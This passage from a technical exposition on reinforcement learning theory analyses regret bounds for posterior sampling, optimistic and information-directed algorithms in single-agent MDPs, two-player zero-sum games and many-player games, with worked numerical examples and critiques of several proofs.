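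Lattimore and Szepesvári's version of the information proof has the same form, since an extra loss of α in every round adds αT to the regret. Setting the error to order 1/√T, as Liu and colleagues suggest, requires knowing T in advance. If T is unknown, allowing an error of 1/√t in each round t adds at most 2√T/(1−γ) to the regret, ignoring the constant in the theorem.

More accurate planning requires looking further ahead. Liu and colleagues show that value iteration, which calculates values backward from a cutoff, needs a lookahead of

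$$U \ge 1+\left\lceil\frac{\log(L/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\gamma)}\right\rceil$$

steps, where L is the largest possible value. With γ = 0.99 and L = 100, an error of 0.01 requires 918 steps, and an error of 0.001 requires 1,147. A run 100 times longer therefore needs only 25% more lookahead.

This is practical for value iteration if there are few states, because the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. A full tree search over two actions at every step must examine about $2^{918}$ paths. Liu and colleagues used tree search with a limited breadth in several of their experiments, so a √T guarantee would require showing separately that the search finds good enough plans.

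### Powers of H and the effective horizon

Long episodes raise regret because one wrong prediction can affect all the rewards that follow, which explains the factor H in PSRL's bound of $HS\sqrt{AT}$. The total reward of an episode lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, or H/4 per step on average. A more careful proof can use this to reduce the factor H to √H, as in the rate of $\sqrt{HSAT}$ that Osband and Van Roy conjectured.

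The first term in the bound of Liu and colleagues contains the factor L/(1−γ). If rewards are at most 1, this factor is of order 1/(1−γ)², the square of the effective horizon. One power comes from L, because an error about the next state can change the whole discounted future reward, and the other comes from prediction errors adding up along the path that a policy would follow. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor by 100 and the number of rounds needed for the same average regret by 10,000. If the target is instead a fixed fraction of the largest possible value, which grows tenfold, the number of rounds increases only 100-fold.

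Bounds that use different definitions of regret can't be compared directly, even if they all grow as √T. The next table shows the largest possible regret over 10,000 steps when each step's reward is between 0 and 1 before any scaling.

| How regret is counted | Number of terms | Largest possible term | Largest possible total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step, as in a bandit | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
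| By episodes of 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| By episodes of 100 steps, with total reward scaled to between 0 and 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| By discounted values, with γ = 0.99 | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

A regret of 100 is 1% of the maximum in the first two rows, 100% in the third, and 0.01% in the fourth.

Equal rates can also look different when one bound is written in episodes and the other in time steps. The November 2026 bound for uninformed Markov games is $H^{3/2}S\sqrt{AK}$, where K is the number of episodes. Replacing K with T/H gives $HS\sqrt{AT}$, the same expression as the original PSRL bound.

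Identical formulas can describe different rates. Shufaro and colleagues give a lower bound for MDPs of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$, which looks the same as the rate Osband and Van Roy conjectured. But in the lower bound, T counts episodes, and the total reward of an episode is at most 1. If T instead counts steps, and each step has a reward of up to 1, regret is multiplied by H and T is replaced with T/H, so the bound becomes $H\sqrt{SAT}$. This is $\sqrt{H}$ times the conjectured rate, or ten times for episodes of 100 steps. If both rates are correct, the lower bound must cover harder problems, such as MDPs whose transition probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next.

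## Two-player zero-sum games

Bayesian regret bounds for a single learner extend most directly to two-player zero-sum games. An equilibrium policy guarantees a player at least the value of the game against any opponent, so a learner can sample a game from its posterior and play an equilibrium policy for that game without predicting what the opponent will do. This method, called posterior sampling, has sublinear Bayesian regret against an opponent who learns from the same history, but it can lose at a constant rate to one who knows the true game.

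### Sampling a game and solving it

Yueh and colleagues study a game played over K episodes of H steps, with S states and A and B actions for the two players. Both players see every state, action and reward, so if they share a prior they also share a posterior. In each episode, each player takes these steps:

1. It draws a game from the posterior, independently of the other player.
2. It computes a pair of equilibrium policies for that game.
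3. It plays its own half of the pair until the episode ends.
4. It updates the posterior.

The second step uses max-min dynamic programming, which works backward from the end of the episode. At the last step, each state is a one-round matrix game, and a linear program computes its value. At each earlier step, each entry of the matrix is the immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state. If a pair of actions gives a reward of 0.2 and leads with probability 0.6 to a state with value 0.5, and otherwise to a state with value 0, its entry is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. With 10 steps and 81 states, a player solves 810 small linear programs per episode. Optimistic algorithms need more computation because they also search the plausible games for the most favorable one.

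The players sample different games, so their policies might not form an equilibrium of any game. The proof has to bound the regret of this pair of policies.

### From the sampled games to the true one

Let $J^{M}_{\mu,\nu}$ be player 1's expected reward over an episode of game M under policies μ and ν. Player 1 draws $M_k^1$ and computes the equilibrium $(\mu_k,\tilde\nu_k)$. Player 2 draws $M_k^2$ and plays $\nu_k$. The policy $\tilde\nu_k$ is player 1's idea of how the opponent should play, and nobody uses it. Player 1's regret in the episode is

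$$\Delta_k = J^{M^{\star}}_{\mu^{\star},\nu^{\star}} - J^{M^{\star}}_{\mu_k,\nu_k}.$$

Lemma 3 in the paper is the posterior-sampling identity: given the history, the sampled and true games have the same distribution. Their equilibrium values therefore have the same expectation, and Lemma 4 uses this to remove the unknown equilibrium:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] = \mathbb{E}\left[J^{M_k^1}_{\mu_k,\tilde\nu_k} - J^{M^{\star}}_{\mu_k,\nu_k}\right].$$

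For a single learner, the corresponding step leaves the same policy in both terms. Here the opponent's policies still differ. Lemma 5 fixes this with the definition of an equilibrium. Inside the game $M_k^1$, the policy $\tilde\nu_k$ is the best reply to $\mu_k$, so replacing it with $\nu_k$ can only raise player 1's reward. The same argument for player 2's sample gives a bound from below:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[J^{M_k^2}_{\mu_k,\nu_k} - J^{M^{\star}}_{\mu_k,\nu_k}\right] \le \mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] \le \mathbb{E}\left[J^{M_k^1}_{\mu_k,\nu_k} - J^{M^{\star}}_{\mu_k,\nu_k}\right].$$

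Each outer term compares the same pair of policies in two games, so it measures only the sampled game's error along the path that play takes.

Lemma 6 bounds these errors with confidence sets. After N visits to a state and pair of actions, the set contains every game whose next-state probabilities lie within

$$\beta_k = \sqrt{\frac{14S\log(2SABKt_k)}{\max\{1,N\}}}$$

of the observed frequencies, where $t_k$ is the time at which episode k starts. The true game falls outside the set with probability at most 1/K. By Lemma 3, so does the sampled game. A failure costs at most 2H in an episode, so over K episodes the two kinds of failure add at most 4H. The remaining work is to add up the widths over all visits, as in the proof for PSRL.

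Theorem 1 covers self-play:

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Regret}(K)]\right| \le 37HS\sqrt{ABKH\log(SABKH)}.$$

Under Theorem 2, player 2 can use any learning algorithm. Only the upper bound in Lemma 5 still holds, because the lower bound requires player 2 to sample from the posterior. The theorem therefore has the same right-hand side but no absolute value. Apart from constants and logarithms, this is the original PSRL bound with AB action pairs in place of A actions.

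### The constant and the predator–prey experiment

With S = 10, A = B = 4 and H = 10, the theorem improves on the trivial limit of 2KH only when

$$3{,}700\sqrt{160K\log(1{,}600K)} < 20K,$$

which requires about 143 million episodes, or 1.4 billion moves. To guarantee an average regret of at most 1 per episode, a twentieth of the maximum, takes about 71 billion episodes.

Yueh and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a chase game. Two players stand on a 3×3 grid whose edges wrap around, and both choose a direction at each step. A player moves as intended with probability 0.75, in the opposite direction with probability 0.05, and to each side with probability 0.1. Player 1 earns the distance between the players divided by √8, so it tries to get away from Player 2. Episodes last 10 steps and start from random positions. Both players know the rewards but not the movement probabilities.

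Player 1 used posterior sampling against three kinds of opponent, with 50 runs for each. Its regret was highest against an opponent who knew the true game and played its equilibrium policy. It was lowest against fictitious play, which estimates the game and player 1's habits from past frequencies and plays the best reply. In self-play, regret stayed close to zero.

For a game of this size, the theorem's bound becomes informative only after more than 11 billion episodes. Part of the gap arises because the players' priors included structure that the bound does not account for. Each player's movement depends only on its own position and chosen direction, so there are 72 distributions over nine cells to learn, rather than the 1,296 distributions over 81 states that the theorem allows for.

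Neither theorem applies to the experiment, which measured regret in a single game with one fixed set of movement probabilities. Theorem 2 also excludes the best-informed of the three opponents, because it covers only opponents who respond to the shared history. Regret in the chase still appeared sublinear against that opponent. Perhaps this is because random moves carry both players to every cell, which makes information hard to withhold, whereas in other games an informed opponent can withhold it completely.

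### An opponent who knows the game

The earlier matrix game of O'Donoghue and colleagues is such a case. The opponent picks a row and the learner picks a column. The learner receives r for row 1 and column 1, −1 for row 2 and column 2, and 0 otherwise, where r is equally likely to be 1 or −1. If r is 1 and the opponent always picks row 2, the learner never observes r, and posterior sampling loses 1/4 per round on average.

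This seems to conflict with Theorem 2, which covers any learning algorithm and includes matrix games as the case S = H = 1. The results differ in two ways. O'Donoghue and colleagues fix the game at r = 1, whereas the theorem averages over the prior. Their opponent also knows r.

Averaging over the prior is not enough to resolve the conflict. An informed opponent who always picks row 2 when r is 1, and picks each row half the time when r is −1, still causes a Bayesian regret of 1/8 per round. After about six million rounds, the total regret would exceed the bound in Theorem 2, so the theorem cannot hold against informed opponents.

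The proof fails at the identity. Yueh and colleagues update the posterior using the probabilities of the observed states and rewards, but not those of the opponent's actions. This is correct if the opponent's policy depends only on the history, because its actions then have the same probability in every possible game and cancel out of Bayes' rule. An informed opponent acts differently in different games, so its actions are evidence about the game. Ten straight choices of row 2 are 1,024 times more likely when r is 1 than when r is −1, but the learner's posterior stays at one half.

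Suppose instead that the learner knows how the opponent's strategy depends on r and updates on the opponent's moves. After n choices of row 2, the probability that r is −1 falls to $1/(2^n+1)$. The learner soon stops choosing column 2, and its total regret when r is 1 is only 0.63. The rest of the proof of Theorem 2 also still holds, since the confidence sets are valid however the opponent chooses its actions.

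| Opponent | What the learner updates on | Regret over 10,000 rounds if r = 1 | If r = −1 | Bayesian regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not know r, always picks row 2 | Rewards | 2,500 | −2,500 | 0 |
| Knows r, plays its equilibrium strategy | Rewards | 2,500 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Knows r, plays its equilibrium strategy | Rewards and the opponent's moves | 0.63 | 0 | 0.32 |

Both differences therefore matter. Posterior sampling would work if the learner updated on an informed opponent's moves, but in practice the learner would rarely know the opponent's strategy well enough to do so.

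### Why optimism survives an informed opponent

O'Donoghue and colleagues point out that posterior sampling can have high regret in a game without gaining information, because the opponent can steer play away from informative outcomes. Posterior sampling is vulnerable because its optimism is random. In some rounds it draws a game worse than the true one, and the cautious strategy it then adopts may be poor.

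An upper-confidence-bound algorithm is optimistic in every round. The version for matrix games estimates each payoff by its observed average, adds a bonus of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2mnT^2)}{\max\{1,N\}}},$$

and plays the equilibrium strategy of the resulting matrix. Here m and n are the numbers of rows and columns, and N counts how often the players have reached that entry. If every inflated payoff is at least the true one, the inflated game is worth at least as much as the true game, and the learner's strategy guarantees that amount in the inflated game whatever row the opponent picks. The learner can therefore fall short in a round by at most the bonus on the entry that comes up, on average. Each visit shrinks that entry's bonus, so the opponent cannot exploit an overestimate without helping to correct it.

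For payoffs between 0 and 1, worst-case regret is at most

$$1 + 2\sqrt{mnT\log(2mnT^2)}.$$

When each player has two actions, this bound is about 1,812 over 10,000 rounds. It holds in every game and against every opponent, including one who knows the payoffs and the learner's current mixed strategy.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also analyze K-learning, a Bayesian method that favors uncertain payoffs by evaluating them with a risk-seeking utility. Its Bayesian regret is at most $2\sqrt{mnT\log n\,(1+\log T)}$, or about 1,064 in the same case. In the game with unknown r, K-learning always picks column 1. If r is 1, this is the equilibrium strategy. If r is −1, the opponent can exploit this choice only by picking row 1, which reveals r. But the bound's proof treats the opponent's strategy as a function of the history, so the bound does not strictly cover an opponent who knows the payoffs.

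In simulations of rock-paper-scissors with noisy payoffs, posterior sampling did well in self-play over 1,000 rounds but lost heavily to an opponent who played the best reply to its strategy in every round. When two copies of Exp3, an algorithm designed for low external regret, played each other, their strategies cycled around the equilibrium without converging, but against the best-replying opponent, Exp3's strategy slowly approached equilibrium.

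A second experiment used a random game with ten actions for the learner and five for its opponent. In one version, the opponent's strategy changed at random every 50 rounds, and in the other, it always played the best reply.

| Algorithm | Average reward, changing opponent | Average reward, best-replying opponent | Rounds with negative reward, best-replying opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior sampling | 0.787 | 0.027 | 37.4% |
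| Upper confidence bounds | 0.995 | 0.299 | 18.8% |
| K-learning | 0.935 | 0.421 | 5.1% |
| Exp3 | 1.092 | 0.180 | 19.5% |
| Upper confidence bounds, ignoring the opponent | 1.269 | −1.710 | 100% |

The last algorithm treats the game as an ordinary bandit. It earned the most when the opponent was not trying to beat it, but it lost in every round when the opponent was trying to.

Optimism can increase regret in easy games. Maiti and colleagues consider a game that pays the learner 2/3 when both players choose their first action, 1/3 when both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. They show that an opponent can force regret of at least order √(T log T) on the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, even when payoffs have no noise. Their own algorithms have regret of order (log T)² in this game, which is within a factor of log T of logarithmic regret. O'Donoghue and colleagues had conjectured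 that logarithmic regret is impossible in general against all opponents.

### Play that never restarts

Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues apply posterior sampling to a game without episodes, where the benchmark is the long-run value J(θ). Because the game never restarts, the learner has to decide when to sample a new game from the posterior. Each new policy can increase regret by as much as the span of the game. In this subsection, H is an upper bound on the span and A is the number of joint actions. The learner has to resample rarely enough to limit these increases in regret, but often enough to avoid acting on an old sample for too long.

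The algorithm PSRL-ZSG creates its own episodes, starting a new one when the current episode has become one round longer than the last, or when the number of visits to some combination of state and action pair has doubled during the episode. Under the first rule alone, episodes would last 1, 2, 3, … rounds, which makes about 1,400 episodes in a million rounds. The second rule ends an episode early when the learner has gathered much more data about some part of the game. Together, the rules allow at most $\sqrt{2SAT\log T}$ episodes, so the regret from switching episodes grows only slightly faster than √T.

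The proof splits regret into two parts, one of which is the gap between the true value J(θ) and the values $J(\theta_k)$ of the sampled games, weighted by the lengths of the episodes. The identity would make this gap zero on average if the learner fixed each length in advance. But the length depends on what happens during the episode, and therefore on the true game. The proof replaces each length with the longest one the first rule allows, which the learner knows at the start of the episode. Since rewards lie between −1 and 0, this replacement adds at most 1 per episode to the regret bound.

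The other part is the gap between $J(\theta_k)$ and the rewards the learner receives. Here the opponent's behavior could cause trouble, because an opponent who keeps changing its policy can't be treated as a fixed part of the environment. The Bellman equation solves this. The learner plays an equilibrium policy of the sampled game, so for every action distribution q that the opponent might use in state s,

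$$J(\theta_k) - r(s,\pi_k,q) \le \sum_{s'}\theta_k(s'\mid s,\pi_k,q)\,v(s',\theta_k) - v(s,\theta_k).$$

The left-hand side is the shortfall in one round, and the right-hand side is the rise in v that the sampled game predicts. If the predictions were exact, the rises over an episode would add up to v at the last state minus v at the first, which is at most H. Any further loss comes from errors in the predicted next state, which shrink as the number of visits grows, as in the episodic proof.

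The resulting bound on Bayesian regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$, up to logarithms. It grows more slowly with $T$ than the earlier optimistic algorithm's bound of $(DS^2AT^2)^{1/3}$. With $D = H = S = 10$ and 16 joint actions, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only after 16 million rounds. The two bounds also measure different things, since the earlier one holds with high probability in each game and the new one is an average over the prior.

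With its constants included, the bound for this example falls below the trivial limit of T only after about 3.8 billion rounds. Like the episodic theorem, it is weak against informed opponents, because the learner updates its posterior only on the states it reaches.

### Information-directed sampling

A learner that controls both players during training can ask for a stronger guarantee. *Provably Efficient Information-Directed Sampling Algorithms for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* defines regret as the sum over episodes of

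$$V^{\star} - V_{\mu_k,\dagger},$$

where † stands for the best reply to $\mu_k$ in the true game. This term is never negative, so losses in one game cannot cancel against gains in another. The learner's score assumes a perfectly informed opponent, but its data come from a second player who knows only the history. The posterior therefore stays correct.

The basic algorithm, MAIDS, chooses the two policies one after the other. The first player looks for a low information ratio against whichever policy ν makes that ratio highest:

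$$\Gamma_k(\mu,\nu) = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}_k\left[V_{\mu^{\star},\nu} - V_{\mu,\nu}\right]\right)^2}{I_k^{\mu,\nu}}.$$

The denominator is the information that the episode would provide about the game. The second player, whose role is to expose the weaknesses of $\mu_k$, then takes $\mu_k$ as given and minimizes a similar ratio. The numerator of this ratio is the squared expected gap between the second player's policy and the best reply to $\mu_k$.

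In the game with unknown r, this rule makes the first player choose column 1 with probability 3/4, exactly as posterior sampling does. The second player always picks row 1, because row 2 would reveal nothing. Each round then reveals r with probability 3/4. Until r is revealed, the first player's expected regret against a best reply is 1/4 per round, so its total Bayesian regret is 1/3. Posterior sampling failed in this game because the opponent hid the information, whereas under this rule the second player seeks it out.

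For the general bound, the paper splits regret at the value of the policies that the players actually use:

$$V^{\star} - V_{\mu_k,\dagger} = \left(V^{\star} - V_{\mu_k,\nu_k}\right) + \left(V_{\mu_k,\nu_k} - V_{\mu_k,\dagger}\right).$$

Posterior sampling has an information ratio of at most $4H^3SAB$ against every ν, and the first player's worst ratio under MAIDS can be no larger. The whole run provides at most $2S^2ABH\log(SKH)$ of information about the game. Multiplying these two limits and K and taking the square root bounds the first bracket, and the second works in the same way. Together they give

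$$\text{Bayesian regret} \le 8S^{3/2}ABH^2\sqrt{K\log(SKH)}$$

for every prior. With S = 10, A = B = 4, H = 10 and rewards between 0 and 1, this falls below the trivial limit only after about 48 billion episodes. Learning a policy for the second player requires a separate run with the roles reversed.

MAIDS is also hard to compute because it searches over all pairs of policies. Reg-MAIDS replaces the ratio with a sum, the expected reward plus λ times the information. This sum equals the value of a single game with averaged transition probabilities and a bonus for uncertain ones, so the first player only has to solve that game. Finding the second player's reply is an ordinary single-learner problem. Reg-MAIDS has the same regret bound as MAIDS when λ grows roughly as √K, where K is the number of episodes, so the learner must know K in advance.

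The third version, Compressed-MAIDS, learns only an approximation of the game. It groups possible games into cells so that no pair of policies has values more than ε apart in two games from the same cell, and it tries to identify the cell. If $I$ is the information that the run provides about the cell, the bound is

$$4\sqrt{KH^3SAB\,I} + 4K\varepsilon.$$

In the paper's example, a game has two equally large parts, and the rewards in one of them are negligible. Ignoring that part reduces the bound by a factor of $\sqrt{S}\,(AB)^{1/4}$, which is 20 for 100 states and four actions per player. The trade-off is the same as in the compressed analysis of bandits with many actions, except that here the algorithm itself changes.

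### A worst-case guarantee for posterior sampling

All the results for posterior sampling so far average over a prior. Xiong, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *A Self-Play Posterior Sampling Algorithm for Zero-Sum Markov Games*, give one that holds in each game, also measured against the best reply. Their algorithm draws an estimate f of the values of the players' actions instead of a complete game, and it changes the prior by a factor of

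$$\exp(\lambda V_f),$$

where $V_f$ is the value that f assigns to the start of an episode. The factor makes favorable estimates more likely. A second player, called the booster, also draws from an adjusted posterior, but one that favors low values, and plays its best reply to the main player's policy.

The adjustment replaces the posterior-sampling identity in the proof by raising the sampled values. Expanding the main player's regret leaves a term $V^{\star} - V_f$, which is zero when averaged over a correct prior. In a fixed game, this term may be positive in every episode without the adjustment.

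In the game with unknown r, the value to the learner is 1/2 higher if r is 1, so the adjustment multiplies the odds of r = 1 by $e^{\lambda/2}$, which is about 148 when λ = 10. If r is 1 and the opponent always picks row 2, a learner that starts from even odds would choose column 2 about once in 300 rounds and lose about 33 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 2,500 for ordinary posterior sampling. In the theorem, λ grows with the number of episodes, so the remaining loss would almost disappear.

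For games whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features, Xiong and colleagues obtain a worst-case regret bound of order $H^2d\sqrt{K}$, up to logarithms. This is smaller by a factor of √d than the bound for an earlier optimistic algorithm, mainly because they add optimism only to the starting value rather than at every step. A game with finitely many states and actions fits the model with d = SAB. For the sizes used above, the factor in front of √K is 16,000, compared with about 50,600 for MAIDS, ignoring constants and logarithms.

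The guarantee requires that the set of candidate estimates contain the true values and be complete, meaning that one more step of lookahead from any candidate gives another candidate. Adding a single function to the set can destroy completeness. Xiong and colleagues warn that drawing from the adjusted posterior may be computationally infeasible.

In *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL*, Qiu, Dai and colleagues remove the completeness condition by sampling models of the game instead of value estimates. They keep the optimistic adjustment and prove sublinear worst-case regret for self-play and for a learner who faces an arbitrary opponent. Their results include some games where the players cannot fully observe the state. Because the bounds hold for a fixed game, the opponent may choose its policies based on that game.

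## How regret grows with the number of agents

The bounds for two-player games contain the product AB of the players' numbers of actions. With more players, this product grows exponentially, yet in some models the number of players hardly affects the bound. The number of agents, N, can enter a bound in four ways:

- **Adding up players.** If each player's regret is at most R, the total is at most NR. The bound that Xie and colleagues claim for teams of language models, of order N√T/(1−γ), is a bound on such a total.
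- **Joint actions.** N players with A actions each have $A^N$ joint actions, and a learner may have to try many of them.
- **Unknown parameters.** Each additional agent may bring new quantities to learn, such as how its own state responds to its actions.
- **Shared data.** Agents that face the same unknown environment can pool what they observe, which lowers the regret of each one.

### The number of joint actions

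Suppose $N$ teammates each have four actions and all receive the same reward. A learner that controls the whole team and treats every joint action as a separate arm faces a bandit with $4^N$ arms. Bandit regret bounds grow with the square root of the number of arms, so the bound for this team contains the factor $\sqrt{4^N} = 2^N$.

| Players | Joint actions | $\sqrt{4^N}$ | Individual actions in total | Information bound over 10,000 rounds | Average failures in the code game |
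|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 471 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 32 | 20 | 5,957 | 511.5 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 | 40 | About 270,000 | 524,287.5 |

The information bound is the earlier bound for posterior sampling. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that every joint action is equally likely to be best. For ten players, it exceeds the trivial limit of T for about the first 7.3 million rounds.

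The last column comes from a game in which regret must grow exponentially with the number of players. Each of the $N$ players enters one digit of a secret code, and each digit has four possible values. Everyone receives 1 if the whole code is right and 0 otherwise. If all codes are equally likely, a failed attempt rules out only one of them, so even the best search fails $(4^N-1)/2$ times on average before finding the code. No algorithm can have lower Bayesian regret than this over a long enough run.

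Finding an equilibrium of the same game is easy. If two or more digits are wrong, no player can complete the code by changing only its own digit, so the joint action is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone earns nothing. With ten players, all but 31 of the 1,048,576 joint actions are equilibria of this kind. An algorithm that only has to find some equilibrium can therefore avoid the exponential factor, but the players may earn nothing in the equilibrium it finds.

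### V-learning

Jin, Liu and Wang (2021), in *V-Learning*, let every player learn separately. A player sees the state, its own action and its own reward. For each state and step of the episode, it stores one estimate of its future reward and a probability for each of its own actions. In the version that Tian and colleagues use, a visit to state s has four parts:

1. The player draws an action from the probabilities stored for s.
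2. It observes its reward r and the next state s′.
3. It updates its value estimate to $(1-\alpha_t)V(s) + \alpha_t\,(r + V(s') + \beta_t)$, where t counts the visits to s, $\alpha_t$ is the weight on new data, and $\beta_t$ is a bonus for states with few visits.
4. It updates the action probabilities with a bandit algorithm designed for adversarial rewards.

In the last part, the player divides the loss from its action by roughly the probability of choosing that action, to make up for the visits in which it chose another action and learned nothing about this one.

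Q-learning would store a value for every joint action in every state. With 100 states and ten players who have four actions each, that is about 105 million values for each step. In V-learning, each player stores 100 values and 400 probabilities.

The bandit algorithm keeps the player's external regret low at each state, whatever the other players do, so if all players use it, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. The players do not communicate while they learn, but they need a common random seed to play the resulting equilibrium, because they have to replay policies from the same randomly chosen points in their training.

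According to the survey *Fully Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), V-learning gets within ε of a coarse correlated equilibrium after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^5 S A_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions that any one player has. With ten states, ten steps, four actions and ε = 1, this is 4 million episodes for any number of players, ignoring constants and logarithms. N does appear inside a logarithm in *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which obtains the same rate for a variant of V-learning. That paper also replaces the bandit algorithm with one that has low swap regret. The players then reach a correlated equilibrium, but $A_{\max}$ becomes $A_{\max}^2$, which raises the figure in the example to 16 million.

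Some dependence on the largest action set is unavoidable. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) considers a two-player game in which one player has only one action. The other player then faces an ordinary MDP, so finding an equilibrium is as hard as finding an optimal policy. This takes at least order $H^3SA_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or 40,000 in the example. The remaining gap, a factor of $H^2$, depends on the episode length and not on the number of players.

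Restricting the game does not necessarily improve the rate. In an aggregative game, a player's reward depends on its own action and a summary of the others' actions, such as the total traffic on a road. *Decentralized MARL for Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in Aggregative Markov Games* (2026) adapts V-learning to these games and again obtains a bound that includes the fifth power of the episode length.

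### Nash equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, V-learning also finds a Nash equilibrium. Tian and colleagues report that the best bound for self-play grows with A + B, where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players, while the bound for Q-learning grows with AB. If each player has 100 actions, these factors are 200 and 10,000.

Outside such games, the known bounds for Nash equilibrium are much worse. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Agent RL* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that several earlier algorithms could learn Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria, but with bounds that grow exponentially with the number of agents. The decentralized methods that avoid this growth are not designed to learn Nash equilibria.

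Xiong and colleagues propose a measure of difficulty called the multi-agent decoupling coefficient. It compares a model's errors on policies the players have not yet tried with its errors on past data. If the coefficient is small, a model that fits past data well also predicts new play well, so the players need to explore less. Their algorithm estimates an optimistic payoff for every candidate joint policy, then computes an equilibrium of the one-round game in which the players choose among these policies. When the coefficient is small, the algorithm has sublinear regret for all three kinds of equilibrium.

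The coefficient measures how much data the players need, not how much computation. Ten players with four actions each have about a million deterministic joint policies when there is one state, and about $10^{12}$ when there are two. A practical version would therefore have to restrict the candidate policies.

All these guarantees are worst-case. The multi-player extension of MAIDS, by contrast, has Bayesian bounds.

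### Competing only with the value of the game

Tian and colleagues control one player and treat all the others as a single opponent. If ten players have four actions each, this opponent has $4^9$ = 262,144 joint actions. A version of Q-learning that observes these actions has a regret bound proportional to the square root of their number, which is 512 here. The bound for V-learning does not contain this factor.

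However, V-learning's regret bound grows as $K^{2/3}$, while Q-learning's grows as $\sqrt{K}$. If we ignore the other factors, V-learning's bound is smaller until about $1.8\times10^{16}$ episodes. V-learning also needs no information about the other agents' actions.

The benchmark is the reward the player can guarantee even if everyone else works against it. In the code game this is zero, because any other player can enter a wrong digit. Every algorithm therefore meets the benchmark, even one that never finds the code. As with V-learning in self-play, the bound is worst-case, and it grows slowly with the number of players partly because it requires less of the learner.

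*Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) explains why V-learning has difficulty improving on $K^{2/3}$ regret. Suppose play reaches the same second-step state in each of a million episodes. The opponent causes no loss there in the first 990,000 episodes and a loss of 1 in each of the last 10,000. The average loss over past visits never exceeds 0.01, so the estimates that the first step receives during those last 10,000 episodes total at most 100, while the actual losses total 10,000.

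Forgetting old data faster reduces this delay but makes the estimates noisier. If the learner restarts every W episodes, slow adaptation adds about W to the regret and repeated relearning adds about K/√W. The best choice, W = $K^{2/3}$, makes both terms of order $K^{2/3}$. Liu and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for their earlier algorithm, which uses such restarts with a fixed setting.

Their newer algorithm has worst-case regret of order √K and also avoids any dependence on the opponent's number of actions. But it may have to compare up to $(HK+1)^S$ tables of predicted losses, which is about $10^{40}$ for ten states, ten steps and 1,000 episodes.

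### A game with N players and one unknown matrix

A Bayesian bound that does not grow with N appears in Cohen, He and Wang (2026), *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games*. Time is continuous, and each player i has its own state $X^i$, a vector of d numbers that changes according to

$$dX_t^i = (A X_t^i - \alpha_t^i)\,dt + \sigma^i\,dW_t^i.$$

Here $\alpha^i$ is the player's control, $W^i$ is random noise that is independent across players, and $\sigma^i$ sets the size of the noise. The drift matrix A determines how the state would move without control. It is the same for all players, and none of them knows it.

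Each player's cost is quadratic in its control and in the distance of the players' states from the positions it prefers. The players affect one another only through these costs, since no player's control moves another player's state. Each player wants to minimize its long-run average cost and observes only its own state. Cohen and colleagues suggest electricity consumers as an application. Each consumer has its own price, and all the prices return to normal at the same unknown rate.

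If the players knew A, they would have a Nash equilibrium in which each player's control is a linear function of its own state plus a constant. Suppose the players are nearly identical and have one-dimensional states, weight q on their own position and weight r on their control. The equilibrium control is then

$$\alpha = Ax + \sqrt{\frac{2q}{r}+A^2}\,(x-\eta).$$

The first term cancels the drift, and the second pulls the state towards a target η that depends on all the players' costs. With q = r = 1 and A = −0.5, the strength of the pull is 1.5.

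Each player learns A by posterior sampling. It draws a matrix from its own posterior and applies the equilibrium control for that matrix. The players do not need to coordinate their draws. The rules for ending an episode are similar to those of PSRL-ZSG, except that a halving of the determinant of the posterior covariance replaces the doubling of a visit count, and every episode lasts at least one unit of time.

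The regret of player i is

$$R^i(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T f^i(X_t^i,\alpha_t^i;m^{-i})\,dt - T\lambda^i(A)\right],$$

where $\lambda^i(A)$ is the player's average cost in equilibrium. The function $f^i$ gives its current cost if the other players' states follow their long-run equilibrium distribution $m^{-i}$. Cohen and colleagues bound this regret by order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ for each player, whatever N is.

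### Why the bound does not contain N

The proof splits regret into three parts:

- **Sampling error.** This is the difference between the equilibrium costs of the sampled matrices and of the true one. By the posterior-sampling identity, it is at most a constant times the number of episodes, which is of order $d\sqrt{T\log T}$.
- **The change in position.** A player may start in a better or worse state than it ends in. This part does not grow with T.
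- **Prediction error.** The total squared error of the sampled matrices is of order log T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the resulting loss is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$.

The theorem multiplies the rate by the smaller of $d$ and $\lVert\sigma^i\rVert^3\sqrt d$. But the proof adds its parts together, so it supports the larger factor.

The log T bound on squared errors also needs more justification. The proof replaces the algorithm with one that draws a single matrix at the start and keeps it, and assumes that both have the same posterior uncertainty on average. But the two algorithms control the state differently, so they collect different data. Logarithmic growth is still plausible because the noise pushes the state in every direction, which provides information about all of A under any stable control.

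The bound does not depend on N for several reasons. There is only one matrix to learn, with d² entries, and a player can learn it from its own state. The other players cannot interfere with its data. They cannot raise its regret by learning badly, because the definition assumes they have already reached equilibrium. Each player therefore faces almost the same learning problem as a single controller.

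The assumptions also limit how strongly the players can affect one another. In each player's cost, the weight on its own position must exceed the combined size of the weights linking its position to the others' positions. If the states are one-dimensional, each player's own weight is 1 and all the linking weights are equal, then each linking weight must be below 1/9 with ten players and below 1/999 with a thousand.

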